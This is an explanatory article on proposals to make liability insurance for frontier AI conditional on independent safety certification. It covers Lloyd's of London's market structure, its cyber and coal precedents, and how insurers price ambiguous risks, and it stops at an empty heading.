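# Lloyd's of London and safety certification as a condition of insuring frontier AI

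## What is being proposed?

Some writers on AI governance want insurers to refuse liability cover for frontier AI until a body independent of its maker has tested it and certified it as safe. Liability insurance pays the damages that a business owes when its work or products harm someone else. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products built directly on them. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which many separate groups of investors accept insurance risks, is an obvious candidate to impose this condition because of its long history with new and unusual hazards.

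The process would begin when a company applies for liability cover. The company may be a developer, which builds an AI model, or a deployer, which uses the model in its own work or products. The insurer would ask for a current safety certificate before quoting a price. A company without one would go to an independent body, which would test the product against a written standard and either issue the certificate or list the faults to fix. The insurer would then decide for itself whether to refuse cover, grant it, or grant it at a price that reflects the test results. It could also make the certificate a condition of the contract, so that a company that let it lapse might not have its claims paid.

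The simplest form of the scheme relies on pressure from the applicant's customers, who often will not sign a contract with an uninsured supplier, rather than on government orders. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an uninsured activity is effectively forbidden. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed safety verifiers, sponsored the research. CSIS's claim is probably too strong for companies rich enough to pay their own damages, which may include the largest AI developers.

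### The insurance terms

A baker who insures her shop pays a yearly price, called the premium, and the most her insurer will pay out is called the limit. If a customer breaks an ankle on her wet floor and sues, her liability cover pays. If her oven catches fire and ruins the kitchen, she needs first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Her policy has an exclusion for floods, so she must pay for flood damage herself. As a condition of cover, a qualified engineer must certify the gas oven every year, and without the certificate she may be unable to buy the policy or collect on it. Her insurer also covers several other shops in the street, and buys its own insurance, called reinsurance, in case one fire spreads to all of them.

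Requiring the engineer's certificate helps insurers with two problems. The first is adverse selection. Bakers with dangerous ovens have the most reason to buy insurance, and an insurer that cannot identify them must charge every baker more to cover them, which drives careful bakers away. The second is moral hazard, which occurs when an insured baker puts off cleaning the flue because he no longer bears the full cost of a fire. Requiring the certificate before the sale helps with adverse selection, and requiring it again each year helps with moral hazard.

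Insurers of AI mostly have no safety certificates to rely on. They cannot see which models their customers run and for what purpose, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. CSIS regards this as the most basic reason AI is hard to insure. A trustworthy certificate would supply some of the missing information.

A certification condition only affects companies that have to ask for AI cover. Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI but may still pay for the harm it causes, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) was in silent cover as of March 2026. A deployer with silent cover has no reason to get a certificate. Insurers would first have to exclude AI from their ordinary policies,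 then sell the protection back as affirmative cover, which expressly includes the risk, with the certificate as a condition.

### Standards, audits and certificates

A standard is a written set of requirements. An audit is a check of whether a product or organisation meets them, and a certificate is a formal statement by someone other than the maker that it does. For the baker, these are the gas-safety rules, the engineer's visit and the signed paper.

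The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that companies follow voluntarily and that does not lead to a certificate. Trout and colleagues distinguish such frameworks, which offer principles and are often used internally, from standards, which are rigid enough for an accredited outsider to audit against. They admit that the line is blurry.

An audit need not end in a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outsiders, with access to confidential material, checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and measuring its systems and practices against the relevant standards. The auditors produce a report with reasons, recommendations and a stated level of confidence, which an insurer would still have to interpret. Saparning (2026) complains in *AI Deployment Authorisation*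 that today's AI audits "produce reports, not licenses" and that the audited vendors typically commission them.

A certificate shows only whether a standard was met, so its usefulness to an insurer depends on what the standard requires. Trout and colleagues compare two kinds of question found in existing AI standards to asking whether a car has brakes and asking within what distance it stops. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires firms to test for reliability but sets no minimum score. It does not mention hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, prescribes specific safeguards against hallucination and makes certification depend on meeting benchmarks in quarterly tests. An insurer that asked only for "a certificate" could receive either one. The comparison calls for some caution because the lead author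 works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up that maintains AIUC-1 and sells AI insurance, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

Certificates also go out of date. The baker's oven changes little in six months, but developers change their models and the surrounding software all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An annual certificate would therefore be much less useful to an AI insurer than to the baker's.

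### A condition that insurers adopt by choice

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, makes the fullest case for a voluntary scheme. Its 37 authors come from insurers such as Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, several universities and research institutes, and AI companies. Four list AIUC as their employer, one works at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. According to the title page, authorship does not imply endorsement by the authors' organisations.

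The paper seems to firmly support better treatment for certified customers and to regard denying cover to uncertified ones as a possibility. Its table of recommendations says reinsurers should encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a signal when judging a risk, "and possibly as a minimum requirement for insurability". Its summary goes further and describes standards that set the minimum requirements. However, its recommendation for insurers themselves is only to reward customers who adopt a robust standard.

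The stricter suggestion is sensibly addressed to reinsurers. An insurer that insists on a certificate by itself may lose the customer to a rival that does not, whereas a reinsurer stands behind many insurers and can press the same requirement on all of them. Trout and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom when insurers compete hard for business. They think a shared standard would help prevent one by setting a minimum, but they do not think the minimum is enough. A certified agent that trades on its own for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm may share the same model and safeguards and still pose very different risks, so the insurer has to judge the use as well as the certificate.

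AIUC already runs a small version of the scheme. According to CSIS, it makes its insurance conditional on certification against AIUC-1, with third-party evaluations every quarter, and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. AIUC both maintains the standard and sells the insurance, so its sales are weak evidence that certified products cause fewer losses. AIUC-1 also contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so the certificate covers a product built on a frontier model but not the model's developer.

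*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist (two AIUC co-founders and a consultant to the firm), describes smaller AI vendors that need insurance to win contracts with large companies and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get coverage. If that is right, these vendors have a commercial reason to seek certification even though no law requires it.

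Saparning goes a good deal further and would tie cover to a live digital certificate. The certificate would apply to one deployment: a particular system, in a particular use, under a particular jurisdiction. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with human goals and professional rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). In safety-critical settings the default rule approves it only if

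min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ stands for the thresholds that the jurisdiction sets for that field of use. Because the rule looks at the lowest score, excellent control cannot make up for poor record-keeping. (The rule only works if a high "risk" score means a safe system, which is the reverse of how the paper defines the word.) The certificate would carry an expiry date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or a change to the system. A company operating without an active certificate would lose its liability cover.

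Under Saparning's timetable, insurers would adopt this requirement in 2026 and 2027, starting with hospitals, power grids, ports, autonomous vehicles and financial clearing, and legislators would then write the thresholds into law. The proposal names no insurer that has agreed to take part. It also doesn't explain why customers would stay with the first insurer to demand the certificate, a problem that leads others to propose that reinsurers or the law impose the requirement.

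Not every version needs an independent certifier. In *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, insurers would audit AI systems themselves and refuse to cover demonstrably unsafe designs, or charge prohibitive premiums for them. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023), a paper on software for medical diagnosis, argues that insurance could itself "serve a certification role", since an insurer's willingness to cover a product suggests that its risk is limited or at least measurable. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, asks insurers to require practices such as adversarial testing, model documentation and incident response plans instead of excluding AI altogether.

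### A condition backed by compulsory insurance

If insurers refuse to cover a company, it can still sell its product uninsured and may be unable to compensate the people the product harms. Compulsory insurance is meant to prevent this, because a company that no insurer will accept could not lawfully operate.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) makes this argument about frontier developers. Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston and one of the July report's 37 authors. Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover developers must carry and check insurers' solvency and conduct. Insurers would judge whether models are safe, so the government would not have to. They could employ their own specialists or hire an independent evaluator, and could make continued cover depend on the developer fixing any problems found.

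In Weil's proposal, the insurer's assessment largely replaces a separate safety certificate. Weil distrusts certifiers whom developers choose and pay, and he wants safety to be judged by a firm that loses money when it is wrong. The policy would cover the developer as a whole, with a new assessment after any significant change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. That partly addresses the worry about certificates going out of date. The developer would also remain fully liable for harm, whereas some certification bills would shield certified companies from lawsuits.

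The idea has an older source in nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues for mandatory insurance against catastrophic AI risks and cites the regular inspections that nuclear insurers carried out with specialised engineers. It also argues that insurers often neglect safety research because their rivals would share the benefit, but that they would almost certainly have to pool their funds to cover catastrophic risks, which would remove this competition. The argument depends on the pool forming and has little bearing on ordinary AI liability cover, for which insurers compete. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and Turing Award winner, has also called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, on the nuclear model.

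### A certificate that only lowers the price

A less strict proposal would let anyone buy cover and charge certified customers less. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower premiums, or restore cover they had withdrawn, for systems verified against a recognised standard. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines a business that would combine insurance with advice on reducing AI risk. The post describes frontier developers as poor customers and proposes starting with law firms instead. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, say some insurers are considering cover tailored to how well a business manages its AI.

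The discount is the least demanding option for everyone. It keeps uncertified products insured, so their victims can still collect, but it also keeps those products on sale. Its effect on safety depends on its size, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, writing in Lawfare, expect little or no discount. They think liability insurers will set premiums by crude measures such as a firm's size and industry, as cyber insurers have tended to do, because judging the safety of each firm's AI is so difficult. Firms would then learn that spending on safety does not reduce their premiums. Trout replied in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that insurers have considerable room to reduce harm, but agreed that many conditions would have to be met first.

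In practice, a discount for certified applicants can be hard to distinguish from a refusal to insure uncertified ones. A surcharge that no uncertified applicant can afford amounts to a refusal, and an insurer that requires a certificate but waives the requirement for valued customers is in effect offering a discount.

### Where Lloyd's stands

Lloyd's has not adopted a certification condition for AI and has given no public sign that it endorses one. No published proposal appears to name Lloyd's as the body that would impose the condition; advocates write about insurers in general. Trout and colleagues ask the Council of Lloyd's, the market's governing body, to track exposure to frontier AI, commission catastrophe scenarios, collect figures on AI cover and press insurers to end silent cover, but they do not ask it to require certificates.

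The market's own publications are more exploratory. In *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025), the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for underwriting businesses at Lloyd's, described itself as "at the start of the journey". It was studying how AI might cause losses under different policies, and how model clauses might insure, limit or exclude them. Its later survey, *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* (2026), found that 93 percent of respondents were building governance frameworks for their own use of AI. This figure does not measure whether they ask customers for proof of safety.

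Lloyd's has also given a place in its Lab, a programme for start-ups, to Testudo, whose method is nearly the opposite. Testudo told Insurance Times that it doesn't need to connect to a customer's internal systems and can therefore quote a price the same day. A Lloyd's executive said the market was proud to support it. Supporting one start-up is not a policy against certification, and other underwriters at Lloyd's remain free to ask for more. The *2026 Strategy* calls Lloyd's "a marketplace and a Society for its members". Lloyd's could require certification by central instruction, or individual underwriters could require it one policy at a time.

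## What is Lloyd's of London, and who there could impose such a condition?

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace and does not itself insure anyone. It grew out of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in late 17th-century London, where shipowners met people willing to insure their voyages, and Parliament made it a corporation in 1871. Its members accept risks on their own account, as the legal publisher i-law explains, and the Council of Lloyd's regulates them. A report that Lloyd's had refused to insure uncertified AI could therefore mean that one firm in the market had turned a customer away, or that the Council had ordered every firm to refuse such customers.

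Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, traces its origins to the same coffee house as Lloyd's of London but is a separate organisation. Lloyds Bank, which has no apostrophe, is unrelated to either.

The insurers in the market are syndicates, groups of investors who put up the money behind insurance policies. A firm called a managing agent runs each syndicate and employs the underwriters who choose its risks. Lloyd's puts the market's premiums for 2025 at £57.9 billion and its capital at £49.5 billion. Lloyd's reports premiums of £34.7 billion for the first half of 2026 in *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test highlights the resilience of the Lloyd's market* (2026). Claims and costs came to 90.8 percent of premiums on the industry's usual measure, so the market as a whole made an underwriting profit.

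### From broker to syndicate

Suppose a company sells an AI system that schedules hospital operations and wants liability cover with a limit of £20 million. It hires a broker, who writes up the risk and takes it to an underwriter known for that kind of business. If she likes the risk, she becomes the lead underwriter, negotiates the price and wording, and accepts a share for her syndicate, say 25 percent. The broker then offers the other 75 percent to more syndicates, which usually follow the lead's terms. If the company later owes a patient's family £8 million and the policy covers it, each syndicate owes only its own share, so the lead's syndicate pays £2 million and the others pay £6 million between them.

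*Lloyd's* (2026), a study by Conning, an investment manager that belongs to the insurer Generali, credits this arrangement with spreading large and complex risks across many sources of capital. The arrangement also gives the lead underwriter considerable influence over safety conditions. A lead who wants a certificate can require it in the wording that every follower signs, though the broker can then look for another lead who doesn't ask for one.

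Some business never reaches an underwriter in London. A syndicate can authorise an outside firm, called a coverholder, to issue policies on its behalf under a contract called a binding authority, which sets what the coverholder may accept and on what terms. A software firm in Ohio, for example, might buy a policy backed by Lloyd's from a local coverholder. A certificate requirement would affect that sale only if the syndicate had written it into the binding authority, and these contracts change slowly. When Lloyd's tightened its rules on cyber cover in 2020, it let coverholders carry on under existing agreements until the next renewal.

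### Who runs the market

The Corporation of Lloyd's runs the marketplace. According to Lloyd's, the Corporation provides the premises, holds the licences that let syndicates sell insurance abroad, and regulates the firms that trade there. The Council makes the rules under a 1982 Act of Parliament. When people say Lloyd's has ordered syndicates to do something, they mean the Corporation and the Council.

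The Corporation also protects the Central Fund, which gives members a reason to care about each other's underwriting. Claims fall first on the syndicate's own premiums, which its managing agent holds in trust, and then on capital its members have deposited. That deposit must be 35 percent larger than what the syndicate would need to withstand all but the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes. If both run out, the Council may use the Central Fund, which Conning says is financed by yearly levies on the market. If a syndicate insured thousands of businesses that all relied on one faulty AI model, and the claims exhausted its money, its more careful competitors could end up paying some of those claims.

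The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) drafts specimen policy wording and speaks for its members, the managing agents. It cannot order them to use anything.

Financial regulators have authority over the Council. *Part XIX Lloyd's* (2008), part of Britain's main financial services law as it then stood, let the regulator direct the Council to use its powers in support of a specified objective. A regulator with that power could, in principle, make the Council require certification even if the Council objected. It would presumably have to justify the order on the grounds of insurers' stability or their treatment of customers, since it does not regulate software safety.

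### How a certificate could become a requirement

The simplest way to impose the condition is for one underwriter to require a safety certificate, which needs nobody's permission. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a company that manages syndicates at Lloyd's, already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Asking for a certificate as well would be a modest change, but it would affect only Beazley's customers and those of any syndicates that followed its lead.

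The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) could help by publishing a model clause that makes cover depend on a current certificate. Underwriters would not each have to draft their own, and brokers would come to expect it. But the LMA calls its clauses "purely illustrative" in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* and leaves members free to change them. A model clause has more force when Lloyd's requires that kind of wording. *Providing clarity on cyber and US excess casualty cyber clauses* (2023) explains that after Lloyd's began requiring certain cyber wording, the LMA reviewed clauses against the requirements and published a list of those that passed. Underwriters who choose a clause from such a list avoid having to defend its wording to Lloyd's.

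Lloyd's could also act through business plans. Under its published rules, a managing agent may underwrite only according to the plan agreed for the syndicate, and must notify the Council immediately of any departure from it. The Council may prescribe what the plans contain, so it could ask each syndicate how much AI business it expects to write and what proof of safety it will demand. The Corporation could then challenge a plan that depended heavily on uncertified products. This would let Lloyd's treat inexperienced syndicates more strictly than expert ones, but it would be hard for outsiders to observe.

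Finally, Lloyd's could issue a market-wide instruction, usually in a formal notice called a market bulletin. The Council may give directions to managing agents for purposes that include protecting the Society's assets, such as the Central Fund. An instruction would apply to every syndicate at once, so it comes closest to what most people would understand by "Lloyd's requires a certificate". Lloyd's has issued such instructions on cyber insurance, but on coal it made only a request, which had much weaker results.

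### The 2019 instruction on silent cyber cover

By 2019, many ordinary policies covered damage from hacking or software failure without mentioning it. In July of that year, Lloyd's ordered syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded losses from cyber events (Lloyd's, 2019).

Lloyd's introduced the rule in stages. From 1 January 2020, it applied to insurance against damage to the policyholder's own property, in 19 classes of business ranging from power stations to racehorses. Liability insurance and some reinsurance were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021, after a working group considered the details. Where local law prevented an underwriter from changing the wording, managing agents had to assume the policy covered cyber losses when adding up their exposure. Lloyd's said it would check compliance through its regular oversight of syndicates.

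In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, had already written to all insurers that it expected them to have plans for reducing unintended cyber exposure. So Lloyd's was asking its syndicates for something that the regulator also wanted from their British competitors, which must have made the order easier to accept.

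In April 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association wrote that cyber clauses were still mandatory for nearly all classes of business at Lloyd's. Lloyd's made allowances for particular kinds of policy. For example, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021), Lloyd's accepted that directors' and officers' insurance pays for a director's wrongful act whether or not a cyber event is involved.

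This instruction would be a good model for ending silent AI cover. It is a weaker precedent for certification, because it required underwriters to clarify their contracts but placed no requirements on their customers. A company with very poor computer security could still buy cover as long as the policy stated that cover explicitly.

### The 2022 exclusion for state-backed attacks

Three years later, in August 2022, Lloyd's went further and ordered syndicates to exclude losses from state-backed attacks from every standalone cyber-attack policy from 31 March 2023, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. A hostile government might try to disable a whole country's computers, which would produce claims on many policies at once. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) pointed out that the exclusion could put Lloyd's policies at odds with those sold elsewhere, although Munich Re, one of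 the largest cyber insurers, supported it.

Syndicates responded with clauses that varied widely in scope. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), which Lloyd's published in May, sorts them into seven types. Type 1 excludes every state-backed attack. If an attack outside war seriously impairs one country and also wrecks a company's computers in another, the company could collect under a Type 3 clause but not under a Type 2 clause. Type 4 also covers some losses from wartime attacks, provided the losses occur outside the countries at war. Type 6 consists of clauses that broke the rules but had temporary permission from Lloyd's, and Type 7 of clauses that broke them without permission, or policies with no clause.

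Lloyd's said the market had made considerable progress towards compliance. It required managing agents to report regularly which clauses they were using, but gave no figures for how many policies fell into each type. It told syndicates to stop using Type 7 on insurance policies starting from 1 July 2024, fifteen months after the original deadline, which suggests that some had still not complied. Lloyd's stopped granting new dispensations at the same time.

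Lloyd's was more flexible with Type 4 clauses. During 2024, only syndicates it had assessed as "Advanced" could renew policies with these clauses, and only up to a cap. Lloyd's banned the clauses from January 2025, but syndicates could still cover wartime cyber attacks if they did so expressly, for instance in a separate product. An AI rule might well develop the same way, with Lloyd's letting expert syndicates insure some uncertified systems within limits.

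Even so, a certificate requirement would be much harder to administer than an exclusion. Lloyd's can check an exclusion by reading the policy. To require a certificate, it would have to decide which standards and certifiers counted, and what a syndicate should do when a customer's certificate lapsed partway through the year.

### The coal policy

In December 2020 Lloyd's asked its members to stop selling new cover for thermal coal, oil sands and new Arctic energy exploration from 1 January 2022. Existing cover was to end by 2030, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. Lloyd's called its targets "publicly accountable".

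They turned out not to be binding. In guidance to managing agents the following October, Lloyd's (2021) called an end to such cover "a sensible and pragmatic ambition" but said it was not mandating one and would leave the decision to each managing agent. It would ask syndicates for their environmental strategies during business planning, but would not base oversight decisions on them. Campaigners accused Lloyd's of greenwashing, according to Dyson (2021). The environmental law charity ClientEarth argued in *Lloyd's of London Environmental, Social and Governance Guidance* (2021) that the Council had the legal power to issue binding directions and had chosen not to use it. ClientEarth was pressing Lloyd's to act, and its view of the Council's powers is not a court ruling.

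In September 2025 the new chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, told the Financial Times that Lloyd's would no longer ask insurers to stop covering coal and other fossil fuels, according to IENE's *New Lloyd's of London Boss Gives Insurers Green Light* (2025), a reprint of the newspaper's article. He said that Lloyd's needed to remain "apolitical". Lloyd's position is a little unclear, because Insurance Post's *Tiernan denies Lloyd's has done a u-turn on fossil fuels* reported that he denied a change of course on the day the interview appeared.

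Nobody outside Lloyd's can say with much confidence how many syndicates gave up coal in the meantime. Lloyd's planned to collect data for the whole market and not to publish it by syndicate. The campaign group Insure Our Future cites an estimate that Lloyd's earned $1.95 billion in direct premiums from fossil fuels in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain and includes oil and gas, most of which the policy never covered, so it shows only that the market still insured fossil fuels on a large scale.

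The obvious difference is that Lloyd's ordered the change on cyber but only requested the one on coal. The reason for each policy probably mattered too. The cyber rules protected syndicates from losses they had not priced or could not bear, and a failure could have reached the Central Fund. The coal policy mainly served a public goal on which governments disagreed, and syndicates that followed it gave up business.

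A certification condition for AI could resemble either. Its advocates could present it as a way to stop one defective model from producing claims across the whole market, which is the kind of problem the Council has acted on before. They could instead present it as a way to make AI companies behave better, but a recent policy of that kind fared badly at Lloyd's. An argument based on the market's losses therefore seems much more promising, even for people whose main concern is public safety. It would also tend to produce a narrower certificate, covering the failures that cost insurers money.

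### What advocates want the Council to do about AI

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues made requests that closely follow the cyber precedent. They want the Council or the PRA to issue a notice "encouraging or directing" insurers to end silent AI cover by a given date. They also want the Council to collect figures on AI cover, which might include the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Lloyd's could use those figures to estimate how much the market would lose if a widely used model failed.

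Trout and colleagues also ask the LMA to draft AI definitions and exclusions, and to develop standard application forms. If such a form included a question about certification, every underwriter who used it would see the answer, but none would be obliged to refuse a customer.

The LMA has doubted whether AI needs separate treatment. It regards AI as software, and therefore as a kind of cyber risk that most of its cyber clauses already address. It asks whether, if a program adds the wrong chemicals to drinking water, it matters to the insurer that the program used AI. The LMA's *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses* sorts the clauses by how much AI risk they leave with the insurer. The LMA expects all dedicated cyber policies to provide at least some AI cover.

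On this reading, the 2019 instruction already applies to much of the AI risk at Lloyd's. However, an underwriter may have agreed to cover "computer systems" without considering AI agents or charging for them. An insurer can also state clearly what a policy covers without knowing how dangerous the customer's AI is.

Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, warned the market in a second-quarter message that underwriters do not always make clear whether cyber policies should include liability, according to Reinsurance News' *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors and uncertainty*. She said AI adds to the uncertainty, both because attackers use it and because it raises new questions about what policies cover.

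### Competition law and rival markets

Syndicates compete, and competition law restricts what competitors may agree to do. An underwriter who refuses uncertified products alone runs little legal risk, but a joint refusal by many underwriters could look like a boycott, especially to a developer who could not get insurance. Tiernan gave this as a reason for caution over coal when he told the Financial Times that Lloyd's, as a marketplace, was subject to competition and antitrust law. Sellers (2025), in *Lloyd's loosens fossil-fuel stance as politics harden against "green" agenda*, also connected Lloyd's new position on fossil fuels with limits on how a marketplace can influence its members.

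Those limits did not prevent the two cyber instructions, so competition law evidently leaves Lloyd's some room to impose requirements. A requirement would probably be easier to defend if it protected the market's finances and allowed any competent certifier to qualify. Naming a single certifier would give that body captive customers and its rivals grounds for complaint. Lawyers would need to examine the details in each important country, above all the United States, which accounts for about half of the market's business.

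The other limit is that customers can go elsewhere. Lloyd's estimates its share of the world's property and casualty insurance, which includes liability cover, at about 3 percent. Its premiums of $76 billion are less than 8 percent of the $1 trillion in commercial insurance that it regards as its potential market. A developer that Lloyd's turned away could try insurers in New York, Zurich or Bermuda, or a London insurance company outside Lloyd's. Lloyd's matters more for unusual and difficult risks than these percentages suggest, because other insurers often lack the expertise to cover them. But if several large insurers were willing to cover uncertified AI, a rule at Lloyd's would mostly shift the business to them.

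Reinsurance gives Lloyd's some influence over those other insurers. Syndicates reinsure companies around the world, and the 2024 cyber rules also applied to that business. The rules covered reinsurance contracts with more than 10 percent cyber exposure, and some in which the original insurer had used the clauses that Lloyd's objected to. An insurer in Ohio that wanted reinsurance from Lloyd's might have had to change the policies it sold at home. A certificate requirement could spread in the same way if the insurer could not easily find another reinsurer, so the support of a large reinsurer such as Munich Re would help a great deal.

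Neither the Corporation's current strategy nor the state of the market favours a new rule. According to Conning, Lloyd's has replaced many detailed rules with thirteen broad principles. Its 2026 strategy lists "a historical tendency to dictate rather than enable the market" among its problems. Prices across the market had also fallen by about 3.5 percent by the middle of 2025, and Reinsurance News reports that Lloyd's describes its cyber business as weakening rapidly. Underwriters who are cutting prices to keep customers will be reluctant to demand a certificate as well.

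## How do insurers price a technology with no record of losses?

Insurers usually build a price from three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

expected loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is the chance of a claim in a year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bakeries and pays for about 50 fires a year, at an average of £40,000 each. The frequency is 0.5 percent, so the expected loss for one bakery is £200. The insurer adds perhaps £70 for brokers, staff and claims handling. It must also keep money aside in case there are 150 fires one year. The investors who supply that money want a return, which adds another £30 and brings the baker's premium to £300.

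This works because the insurer has paid for many fires in similar bakeries. But it may never have paid a claim for an AI agent, and the few claims it has heard about may involve models no longer in use. The formula still applies, but the underwriter has to find the numbers some other way.

### Estimates in place of claims

To estimate how often losses will occur, an underwriter can look for a similar risk with a longer history. The Lloyd's Market Association suggests that a firm relying on AI for tax calculations or legal research may be in much the same position as one relying on junior staff, except perhaps in scale. An underwriter could start with how often juniors' mistakes lead to claims against accountants, then adjust for the amount of work the AI does. The comparison fails if the AI makes the same mistake for every client at once.

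Severity is often easier to estimate, because a broken leg costs about the same to treat whether a person or a robot caused the fall. But in its list of possible AI losses, the Lloyd's Market Association notes that courts might award much higher damages for an AI's error than for a human's.

Underwriters can also write loss scenarios, which describe how a loss might happen and what it would cost. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system drops 400 patients from a waiting list, ten of them are seriously harmed, and each claim costs £500,000, for a total of £5 million. If experts think such a failure would happen once every 50 to 200 years, the expected loss is between £25,000 and £100,000 a year. This estimate is only as accurate as the experts' guesses, and it leaves out any kind of failure nobody thought of.

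Since all these estimates may be wrong, insurers limit how much an error can cost them. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow cover with very low limits, according to a report by the Geneva Association (2025), whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. An insurer that badly misjudges a policy with a £1 million limit loses no more than about £1 million on it. As claims come in, the insurer can correct its prices and raise its limits.

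Trout and colleagues doubt that this gradual approach will work for AI agents. They point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so past claims will always describe an earlier technology. Their argument seems right for the frequency of claims but is less convincing for their severity, since typical court awards for an injury or a lost contract change much more slowly than the models do.

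Finally, insurers add a loading for uncertainty, which is an extra charge in case the estimate is too low. Uncertainty can also raise the cost of capital. *Ambiguity and Insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2017) models an insurer that must keep its chance of ruin low and considers the full range of estimates of that chance. Under general conditions, the insurer needs at least as much capital for more ambiguous risks as for less ambiguous ones.

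### How much insurers charge for not knowing

A probability is ambiguous when there is too little data to estimate it or when experts disagree about it. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) measured how much ambiguity adds to a price. They sent questionnaires to the 1,165 North American members of a society of actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, and 469 responded to this part of the study.

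The actuaries priced a one-year warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of failure. Others received the same best estimate but read that the experts disagreed and that the estimate warranted no confidence. The questionnaire also varied whether the parts would fail independently or all together because of a manufacturing flaw.

When failures were independent, the actuaries charged about $1.18 for every dollar of expected loss if the probability was known and about $1.79 if it was ambiguous. When all the parts would fail together, they charged about $1.67 and $2.78. These figures come from inverting the average ratios of expected loss to price. Six actuaries refused to insure the computers, and five of them had the version with an ambiguous probability and parts that would all fail together.

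Standard economic theory does not fully explain why the actuaries charged much more when experts disagreed about a risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance of failure at 10 percent and another at 30 percent, and the insurer trusts them equally. If the insured parts all fail together or not at all, the insurer faces a 20 percent chance of paying for all of them, just as it would if both experts had said 20 percent. The theory therefore predicts the same price in both cases.

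Some actuaries explained on their forms how they arrived at their prices. Many of them calculated the expected loss and then raised it by a rule of thumb. One multiplied a $1,000 expected loss by 100/70 and rounded the answer up to $1,450. Another added 25 percent as a confidence factor. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no guidance in the actuarial literature on how large such adjustments should be.

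*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a second survey, of the prices underwriters would charge to cover a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss, which is an expected loss of $10,000. The survey went to 190 randomly chosen insurance companies, and underwriters at 43 of them returned 171 questionnaires. Where the size of the loss was uncertain, the best estimate was still $1 million, but the loss could be anywhere from nothing to $2 million. The table gives the average prices, excluding expenses and profit, to the nearest $100.

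| Risk | Chance and cost known | Chance ambiguous | Cost uncertain | Chance ambiguous and cost uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

The underwriters charged well above the expected loss even when they knew the probability and size of the loss. For the tank, an ambiguous probability added another $9,500 to the premium, and uncertainty about the size of the loss as well brought it to more than three times the expected loss. AI liability probably belongs in this last category, since insurers know neither how often claims will arise nor how large they will be.

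Reinsurers showed the same pattern, though only 9 percent of those contacted replied. In follow-up interviews, reinsurers said they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact, or could not tell how good their information was. An AI company that will not let outsiders examine its product puts the insurer in this second position, so a credible certificate might turn a refusal into an expensive quote.

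Kunreuther and colleagues proposed a remedy much like certification. Insurers could require tank owners to have an inspection, which would reduce the ambiguity and therefore the price. A test cost roughly $1,000 at the time and would have saved the owner $9,500, based on the average prices in the survey, if it established that the probability was 1 percent. The price would have gone up if the test found a leak.

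The questions were hypothetical, so nobody lost business by quoting too high a price. Competition might well reduce the surcharge in a real market. But insurers also have good reasons to be careful. When several insurers estimate an ambiguous risk, the one with the lowest estimate tends to win the customer, and its estimate is the most likely to be too low. Economists call this the winner's curse. An underwriter may also have more to fear from a visible disaster than from a lost sale.

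### Berliner's nine criteria

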